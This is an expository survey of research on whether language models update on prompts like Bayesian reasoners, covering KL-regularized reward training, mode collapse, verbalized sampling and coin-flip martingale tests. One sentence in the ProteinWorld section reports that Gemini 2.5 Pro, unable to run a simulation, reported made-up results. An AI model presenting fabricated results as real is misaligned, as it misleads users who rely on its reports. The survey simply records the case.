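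These results count against the simple form of the reply. If a thousand obedient people each followed the last order, some would write 1 and others 5, and a model that predicted their texts would divide its probability between the two. The reply could still hold for a 70/30 split, because a person asked for a single draw might well name the more likely option, but an even split has no more likely option. The model could learn from the order which answers were acceptable, but it gave them in the wrong proportions. To explain why, we need to know what distribution post-training aims at.

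### Reward training as a Bayesian update

In reward training, the model generates a text y, a scoring program gives it a reward r(y), and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the model with the highest average reward always writes the text with the highest reward. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the average.

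Developers therefore usually add a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from its earlier distribution. Let p₀ be the distribution before reward training, p the distribution afterwards, and b the weight of the penalty. The training program then tries to maximize

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b × KL(p ‖ p₀), where KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p₀(y)]

The solution takes two steps. First, r(y) equals b × ln exp(r(y)/b), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

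J(p) = −b × Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b))]

The products p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) don't usually add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide each by Z to get a proper distribution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Substituting this gives

J(p) = b ln Z − b × KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*. The best possible model is therefore p\*, which multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r(y)/b) and rescales. Korbak and colleagues derived this for b = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any b.

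This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule if b is 1 and the reward is a log-likelihood. Let E be the event that a reader finds the text inoffensive, and let r(y) = ln P(E | y). Then exp(r(y)) is P(E | y), Z is P(E), and

p\*(y) = p₀(y) P(E | y) / P(E) = P(y | E)

Perfect reward training would then give the same distribution as drawing texts from the original model and keeping each one with probability P(E | y). This training would still be conditioning, with the evidence built into the weights instead of written in the prompt.

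### Counting the same evidence many times

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scoring program gives them rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 (all numbers are invented). With b = 1, the factors are 1, 1.11 and 1.22. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.6, 0.332 and 0.122. Dividing these by their sum, 1.054, gives new probabilities of about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. A smaller b means a weaker penalty and larger factors.

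| Weight of the penalty, b | First text (reward 0) | Second text (reward 0.1) | Third text (reward 0.2) | Equivalent number of equally likely texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.0 |

Reward training can even out a distribution as well as narrow it. At b = 0.1, it makes the probabilities of the three texts more equal, because the rarest one happens to have the highest reward. At b = 0.01, that text has almost all the probability.

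The factor exp(r/b) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/b, so b = 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. A commenter on Janus's *Simulators* essay applied this to real training, giving the weight in one of Anthropic's papers as 0.001, which would mean updating on the same evidence 1,000 times. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that with b = 0.001, if two texts start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

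One could still describe this as conditioning on a single piece of evidence with a likelihood of exp(r/b), but that would mean treating a reward gap of 0.1, which might reflect a slight preference among raters, as near certainty that the lower-reward text is wrong.

With a KL penalty, the optimal model gives some probability to everything the original model could write, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents collapse. But no user will ever see a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, so the distribution can still collapse in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately describes the penalty as counteracting the pressure toward the highest reward, but only with careful tuning.

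The comment under *Simulators* also warned that real training stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the result depends on the path training took. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the original. The formula for p\* therefore gives the direction in which reward training pushes a model, but only an experiment can show how far the model moved. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why, in real training runs, average reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

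### Why equally good answers don't stay equally likely

If two texts have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the original model, whatever the value of b. In mathematics, every correct solution usually gets the same reward, so a rare correct method stays just as rare relative to a common one, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. They propose giving rarer good answers a slightly higher reward, so that all the good answers end up equally likely.

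By this reasoning, responses to a request for a joke should also stay varied if raters like many jokes equally well, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters don't, because people tend to prefer familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful.

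They describe this *typicality bias* with a reward that has two parts, the real usefulness of the text and a bonus of α × ln p₀(y) for being typical. Putting this into the formula for p\* gives

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/b) × exp(usefulness/b)

Among equally useful texts, only the first factor matters. It raises the original probabilities to a power above 1, as a low temperature does. If the same three texts are equally useful and α and b are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If b is 0.01 instead, the exponent is 11 and the first text gets more than 99.9%, so a bias too small to notice in any single rating can determine nearly every output.

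Typicality bias strengthens preferences that the base model already had, so it can't explain all of a chat model's habits. Many chat models name invented characters "Elara Voss". According to Reif and colleagues, that full name appeared in no public records or published text before 2023, so it was not typical of human writing. Such habits more likely come from post-training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced another cliché, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

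### Random numbers, games and poems

Researchers call the concentration of outputs on a few answers *mode collapse*. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) notes that the term comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of model best known for producing images. Janus wrote a post about mode collapse in language models in 2022, and *Verbalized Sampling* cites that post among its sources for the claim that post-training can cause mode collapse.

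The cleanest tests compare a base model with its post-trained versions. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. They collected 1,500 random whole numbers from 0 to 10 from every model. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, with a slight preference for 7, which people also favour. The post-trained versions chose 7 far more often, and their answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread by a standard statistical measure. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

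When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the overall counts of each number became much more even, but the post-trained models usually gave sequences with no repeats. In random sequences of this length, three repeats are the most common result, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models also produced three repeats most often.

An opponent can exploit this predictability. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In a second game, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one.

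| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (percentage points) | Hide-and-seek, rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15 | 76% |
| Tulu, trained on example responses only | −21 | 53% |
| Tulu, with preference training | −34 | 35% |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | 33% |
| Meta's own chat version | −50 | 31% |

Tulu is an open recipe for post-training. The version trained only on example responses came closest to the base model in both games. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

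West and Potts ran a smaller test with four-line poems. People compared poems by the base model and two post-trained versions in contests on four topics. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality in all four contests and never won for pleasantness. People's preference rankings had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This is weak evidence, since each model had only five poems per contest, but it fits the idea that training on human preferences favors agreeable text over surprising text.

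### Which stage of training narrows the output

Jang and colleagues measured the narrowing in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They asked each version to sample from five stated distributions and scored its error from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The base model's average error was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training, and 0.44 after training with rewards for checkable answers.

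More training doesn't cause this by itself. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained on trillions more tokens without instructions had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20. The instruction-trained version's error was 0.54. Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and applied different amounts of the weight change from instruction training. Qwen's error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it.

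Other results attribute more of the narrowing to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding by Liu that training on example responses preserves diversity and preference training reduces it. After post-training, all the answers to a question had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions. The results may disagree because the tasks differ, since a model can lose its ability to imitate a coin while still giving varied answers to questions. But Jang and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model trained on example responses without reward training. If a model narrows this much without rewards, the KL formula can't be the whole explanation.

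### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Requests for random numbers are unusual, but chat models also give similar responses to more typical ones. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For 100 of them, they sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

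The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, the 1,250 responses formed two visible groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

To put a similarity of 0.8 in context, Jiang and colleagues mention that responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they caution that this shows only the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but less than the original comparison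 suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each response compared time to. In 2,150 responses from the original study, the river appeared in 90% and the weaver in 3%. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 81%, followed by many rarer images such as sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

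Neither study has a human baseline, so nobody knows how this compares with people. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that uses it constantly might be predicting people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models had written most of them. For now, the comparisons between base and post-trained models are better evidence that training caused the narrowing.

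Changing the prompt can bring out rarer ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models that they were a poet known for startling imagery, or asked them to avoid what most language models would write, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and twice as many responses were too unclear to classify. We would expect this result if conditioning on the new wording shifted probability toward rarer ideas the model already contained, without creating new ones.

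### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues found a more direct way to recover variety. If you ask a chat model five times for a joke about coffee, it may give you the same one every time, that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. With their method, *verbalized sampling*, you ask once for five jokes along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings also improved by about 26%. More capable models benefited more from the method.

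*Verbalized Sampling* explains this by pointing out that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to whatever prompt it receives. A request for one joke therefore returns the same joke each time, while a request for five returns a list of *different* jokes, because lists in existing text rarely repeat an item. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of giving its most likely joke when asked for one. Five separate requests then produce that joke all five times in 77% of cases, while a single list of five almost never does. Each joke on the list becomes part of the text that the model conditions on, which makes a repeat less likely.

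If this is right, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many answers to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

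The probabilities are useful when someone wants to know how common each answer should be. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one draw at a time from a stated distribution, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The average error was at least 0.43 with all eight. When they asked the model to describe the distribution, or to list many draws in a single response, the error fell to 0.03. A program can then draw from the description with an ordinary random-number generator.

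The prompts above stated the distributions, so the model only had to reproduce them. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model has to estimate what people think. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, each defined by traits such as age, income and political party. They then repeated 100 of these person-question pairs 50 times each, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs. The simulated people's combined answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46 on average. Asking once for the percentages, with no simulated people, reduced the error to 0.22.

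### The tree inside a chat model

In a base model, the alternative answers are separate continuations of the prompt, and repeated sampling finds them. After post-training, a collapsed chat model gives nearly all the probability to one answer when asked directly, so repeating the request rarely produces the others. The model can still produce many of them in a single continuation when asked for a list. A chat model's repeated answers are therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about the range of possible answers.

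Rios-Sialer points out that the helpful assistant is only one set of paths through this tree, and that refusals, other characters and gibberish lie on others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in an experiment for a love story about a nurse, it wrote by default about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story's opening made the nurse male, more same-sex couples appeared, so a few words were enough to reach a different part of the tree. But the default was strong enough that the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman, even after an opening that mentioned the nurse "and his partner".

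Prompts can only work with the probabilities a model already has, and in small models this may not be enough. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. For most kinds of distribution, it could correctly state what the prompt specified. But when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. The best method they tried that required no further training removed only 19% of the error across their tests.

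They then used reward training to widen the distribution. An ordinary reward looks at one response at a time, and no single coin toss is right or wrong. Arabi and colleagues instead had the model answer the same prompt many times and compared each answer with the rest of the group. Their reward for an answer x is

reward = 2 × (target probability of x − share of the other answers that are also x)

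If the target is 30% tails and only 10% of the other answers are tails, an answer of "tails" earns a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. Once more than 30% of the other answers are tails, the same answer earns a negative reward, so the model can't score well by always giving the same answer. After one to three hours of training on a single graphics processor, the probability of heads for the biased coin fell from 68% to 4%, still eight times the target. The model also improved on kinds of distribution it had not been trained on.

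## 2024–2026: do models update on a prompt as Bayes' rule requires?

Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account of prompts assumes a model that matches its training distribution exactly, and no real model does. From 2024 on, several groups tested how closely real models follow Bayes' rule, using tasks such as coin flips, where the correct answer is easy to calculate.

### The coin test

Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely at first. Bayes' rule then gives a simple formula for the next flip:

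P(heads next) = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After three heads and one tail, this is 4/6, or 2/3. One more flip will change it to 5/7 if the coin lands heads, or to 4/7 if it lands tails. Heads has a probability of 2/3 and tails 1/3, so the expected value of the new prediction is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

Under Bayes' rule, the average estimate we expect to have after the next coin flip equals our present estimate. If we expected the flip to raise our estimate on average, we should have raised it already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

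The property holds for any Bayesian who predicts *exchangeable* data (data whose order carries no information). Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used it to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to make up the rest. The made-up patients contain no new information about the drug, so generating some of them first should not change the model's average prediction for the next real patient. If it does, the model is not updating as Bayes' rule requires.

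The test compares the probabilities a model gives, after four coin flips, to heads on the fifth flip and heads on the sixth. A model passes if the two are equal. Conditioning alone doesn't require this, because the sixth-flip probability is by definition just the average of the model's predictions after each possible fifth flip. A model can fail because it predicts a pattern in the flips, such as the frequent switches between heads and tails that people write when they invent coin flips. Falck and colleagues conclude that a model that fails isn't following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". That is too strong, because the model still conditions on the text, but as if the text came from something other than a single unchanging coin.

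### Flips, numbers and patients

In their first experiment, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and had them generate more. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left that range more often.

The other two tasks were harder. When the models continued a list of 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, all except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the last task, which used 80 patient records written in words. In these records, 70% of patients with a certain symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without the symptom.

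A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin should also shrink at a known rate as flips accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closest to the right rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than GPT-3.

They also point out that small errors add up over a long run, so they based their main conclusions on short runs.

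### A preference for heads

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read the models' probabilities for the next flip directly instead of sampling flips. They used 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favored heads.

They then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands heads. This had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Post-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips reduced the error considerably, although even 100 didn't remove it. Larger models were no better at this. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest model was usually further off than the smaller ones.

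The preference for heads doesn't violate Bayes' rule, which covers how to update a prior but not which prior to start with. People may write "heads" more often than "tails". The models' failure to respond to the stated bias is a bigger problem for the conditioning view. Someone who writes that their coins land heads 10% of the time will usually go on to report tails, so under the conditioning view that sentence should make tails more likely, which it didn't in base models of this size.

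### Older evidence counts for less

Gupta and colleagues also changed the coin partway through. The first 50 flips had a 75% chance of heads, and the next 50 had a 25% chance. The models adapted to the new coin faster than the formula for an unchanging coin does, and a version of the formula that gives older flips less weight fit their predictions better.

The discounted version keeps one count for heads and one for tails, both starting at 1. At each flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount γ and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is the heads count divided by the sum of both counts.

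With γ = 0.9 and the flips heads, heads, heads, tails, the heads count goes from 1 to 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 3.10. The tails count goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 1.66. The predicted probability of heads is 3.10/4.75, or about 0.65. If the tail comes first, it has lost some of its weight by the end, so the prediction is higher.

| Order of the flips | Heads count | Tails count | Prediction with γ = 0.9 | Prediction with γ = 1 |
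|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, heads, tails | 3.10 | 1.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tails, heads, heads, heads | 3.37 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a coin flip counts for about a third as much after ten more flips, and even a long history never counts for more than ten new flips. Gupta and colleagues found a best-fitting factor of 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but 0.47 for its post-trained version. At 0.47, the whole history counts for less than two new flips. Gemma's factor also fell after post-training, from 0.49 to 0.31, while Mistral's rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

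Zhang, Yang and Wang (*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, 2025) ran similar tests with a die whose favored face changed after 50 throws, and with random numbers whose average jumped from 2 to −2. The best-fitting discount was below 1 for every model and lower for the post-trained versions. They report that the models' departures from the best-fitting discounted predictor typically made up less than 13% of the total error. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the rest of the error is the gap between that predictor and the true probabilities, and anyone who had to learn the probabilities from the throws would have such a gap.

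Discounting older evidence can be reasonable. A Bayesian who thinks that somebody might swap the coin will give old flips less weight, and in both studies the coin or die did change. Ordinary text changes topic, speaker and scene, so a model trained on it can predict better by giving recent lines more weight.

A predictor that discounts in this way also passes the martingale test. Its prediction moves from 0.65 to 0.72 after heads or 0.53 after tails, and the probability-weighted average of the two is 0.65. Such discounting therefore can't explain the failures that Falck and colleagues found. The example also shows that a predictor can pass the test and still be sensitive to order.

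### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that a model whose predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data isn't an exact Bayesian. They measure, in bits, how much worse its predictions are as a result. For scale, predicting one flip of a fair coin carries a penalty of 1 bit. The two discounted predictions in the table are only about 0.001 and 0.006 bits worse than the exact answer, although they differ from each other by almost 6 percentage points.

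After 256 flips, the extra penalty was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 for one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022. (Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of an even distribution into the models' probabilities, which prevents infinite penalties.)

These figures are hard to reconcile with the steepest discounts. When a coin's bias stays fixed, a discount of 0.95 adds about 0.02 bits to the loss per prediction in the long run, 0.9 adds about 0.04, and 0.47 adds more than 0.4. The Qwen models can't have been discounting as steeply as the post-trained Llama. The models may differ in how steeply they discount, or a model may discount more when the data visibly change.

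A result after 256 flips is also weak evidence for Bayesian updating in particular, because by then a program that reports the share of heads gives nearly the same answer. The two methods differ most when there is little data. After a single example from four possible symbols, copying the observed frequencies gives the other three a probability of zero. The Qwen models, averaged over orders, assigned up to 68% to symbols that hadn't appeared. Their predictions were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the copied frequencies.

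Order matters to a transformer because it receives information about each token's position. Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model so that every example appeared to be in the same position. This cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21 without retraining. On a different task, where the first example was the important one, the same change raised the average penalty from 0.12 to 0.66. A model unaffected by order would do worse on most text, because order usually carries meaning.

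On ordinary tasks, the effect of order varied. Chlon and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen model 1,200 exam questions, each with the same eight worked examples in 16 different orders. The probability of the right answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over the orders didn't clearly improve accuracy. In another test, the models answered questions using up to 60 passages of evidence. Averaging over orders reduced Qwen's loss by about 0.15 bits per token, but Llama's by only 0.014.

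### Repeated answers to one question

Coin flips are an unusual use of a chat model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly in one list, one letter per line, and tracked its probabilities for the next letter.

In a post-trained Llama model, the average probabilities drifted over the first five or so answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when Kim and colleagues started the list with five answers the model had given when asked the question normally.

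The list format seems to have disturbed the model's answers at first. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers averaged its answers over the list. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. The prompt also contained a sample list of letters, though Kim and colleagues say the model took only the layout from it. On the conditioning view, some drift is expected, because the first few lines help to show what kind of list this is.

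Kim and colleagues also trained models to match their early probabilities to their later ones, which reduced the drift further but didn't always make the probabilities more accurate. A model that always gives each of four answers 25%, regardless of the question or the length of the list, passes the martingale test perfectly, even though its probabilities don't indicate which answer is correct.

### Next-token probabilities and stated beliefs

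These experiments measure the probabilities a model uses to choose its next token. In other studies, researchers ask a model what it believes, for instance by having it write "heads: 70%". The conditioning view is about the next-token probabilities, and it treats a written percentage like any other text the model generates. A doctor in a story may say she is 90% sure when the symptoms justify only 60%, and a model that continues the story well should write 90%.

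A model can describe a distribution accurately but fail to sample from it, as GPT-4o did in tests by Jang and colleagues.

The coin test in *BayesBench* (2026) shows a model one flip per turn and asks it to "Predict the next flip", with heads and tails as the options. The test treats the probability the model gives to the answer "heads" as its estimate of how often the coin lands heads. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. The larger models may be overconfident about the coin, but they may also be responding to how the question is asked. A person who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads every time, so a high probability of the answer "heads" doesn't mean that the model expects heads on nearly every flip.

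| Study | What the researchers measured | Main departure from the Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Sampled flips, numbers and patient records | Drift, more often over long runs of flips |
| Gupta and colleagues | Probability of the next flip | Preference for heads, discounting of old flips |
| Zhang, Yang and Wang | Probability of the next throw or number | Discounting of old data |
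| Chlon and colleagues | Probability of the next symbol | Order effects, usually small |
| Kim and colleagues | Probability of the next answer in a list | Drift over about five answers |
| *BayesBench* | Probability of each answer to a request for a prediction | Small models too cautious, large ones often too confident |
| Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors* | Beliefs the model gives when asked | Large errors without reasoning |

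Filbry and colleagues first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. Someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to another that excludes it can lose money whatever happens, by paying 1.10 for bets on both that return at most 1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate chats, most models contradicted themselves in more than half of the 30 scenarios. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in only one scenario. The earlier answers were then part of the prompt, so the models could make later ones fit. This resembles the Hangman experiment, where models kept a secret much better if it stayed in the text.

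Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In twenty questions, the model tried to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The exact probabilities in this game are unknown, such as the chance that a person would answer "yes" when asked whether a bear swims, so the researchers asked the model to estimate each one separately and combined the estimates with Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the beliefs the model gave after seeing all the answers. In the second game, ProteinWorld, the model classified an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments, and the prompt gave every probability needed for the calculation.

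Without written reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program did in both games. The three models that supported reasoning improved a lot when they used it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their errors were close to zero, and the larger Gemma 4 model matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

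A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer, so Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a suitable method, computer simulation. But it couldn't run a simulation and reported made-up results. When it could write and run Python code, its error fell to nearly zero.

This is good news for anyone who wants an AI system to weigh scientific evidence, but it is only weak evidence about whether next-token probabilities follow Bayes' rule, because a reasoning model writes out the Bayesian calculation and then conditions on that text. Early GPT-3 users did something similar when they began a prompt with the first line of a worked solution.

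### Small networks with known posteriors

The tests above compare inputs with outputs. Other researchers looked for Bayesian updating inside networks, starting with small ones trained on tasks with exact answers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*.

In one task, a hidden code matches 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain, so Bayes' rule assigns each of them a probability of 1/15 and assigns zero to the five already used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and the network trained on only 100,000, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing codes.

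A transformer with 2.7 million weights came very close to the exact probabilities, with an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In a second task, the network had to track the state of a hidden Markov model whose probability tables changed with every sequence, and the average divergence was 0.0001 nats. Simple networks without attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier tokens, did far worse on both tasks.

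LSTMs, an older type of network, did best in the GINC experiment of Xie and colleagues but failed in the wind tunnels when they had to track a changing hidden state or look up an earlier pair. The results may differ because GINC used the same five sources throughout, while the wind tunnels supplied new tables or pairs in every sequence.

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires when all its training data come from one well-defined kind of task. Internet text doesn't come from one such kind of task, and nobody knows the exact posterior for it.

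### The search for an evidence axis

A transformer represents each token as long lists of numbers. In the wind-tunnel networks, these lists varied mostly along a single direction, or axis, and a prompt's position on it tracked how uncertain the network was. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looked for a similar axis in models trained on ordinary text.

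They gave the models up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. They compared each model's position on the axis with the uncertainty given by an exact Bayesian calculation. The correlations below are absolute values because their sign is arbitrary.

| Model | Correlation between axis and exact uncertainty | Average error in the model's own uncertainty (bits) |
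|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 | about 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | about 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | about 0.70 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.03 | 0.59 |

In the first four models, the position also moved steadily along the axis as the number of examples grew. This pattern held when the researchers replaced the words with unrelated symbols, but not when they shuffled the labels or removed the examples. The position therefore seems to depend on the evidence and not just on the length of the prompt.

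DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no such axis. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its form of attention, which compresses information about earlier tokens to save memory. As support, they compare it with an older DeepSeek model that uses standard attention and narrows its attention much more strongly from layer to layer. But they report no evidence-axis result for the older model, and the two models also differ in other ways. Compression may have removed the axis, or DeepSeek-V2-Lite may represent uncertainty in a form that this method can't detect.

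The exact calculation is also a doubtful standard here because it uses only the label counts, not the new word's meaning. A model that has learned that "delighted" is a positive word should produce different probabilities from the calculation.

The axis looks like a by-product of the update rather than part of what causes it. When Agarwal and colleagues removed it from five layers of the Pythia model, the axis's correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's accuracy at the task changed by less than 1%.

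Chlon and colleagues found that the 7-billion-weight Qwen model keeps a count of the evidence and that this count affects its next token. A simple formula could recover the number of flips and the number of heads almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. The researchers then copied the part of the activity that carried this information from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the second prompt's prediction 88% of the way to the first's, while copying random parts moved it no closer.

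### How much error the conditioning view can bear

Many predictions of the conditioning view are about which continuation becomes more likely, and these hold even when a model makes fairly large errors in updating. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the label "English:" raised the probability of a translation exercise from 0.30 to 0.77. If a model gave this evidence only half its proper weight, so that every likelihood ratio shrank to its square root, that probability would rise only to 0.60, and the probability of an English translation would be 0.63 instead of 0.72. The model would still translate more often than not, and adding the label would still help.

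A user would also not notice most of the order effects in these studies. They would need about 1,000 outputs for each order of the prompt to reliably tell a probability of 0.65 from one of 0.71.

Errors matter more when people use a model to generate data, as in the simulated drug trial. There, the user wants the exact proportions, and small deviations accumulate over a long run. Errors also matter more when old and new evidence conflict. A predictor with a discount of 0.47 would give almost no weight to an example ten places back, so its predictions would depend almost entirely on the last few examples. Models can't discount all text this steeply, because long lists of worked examples improve their output.

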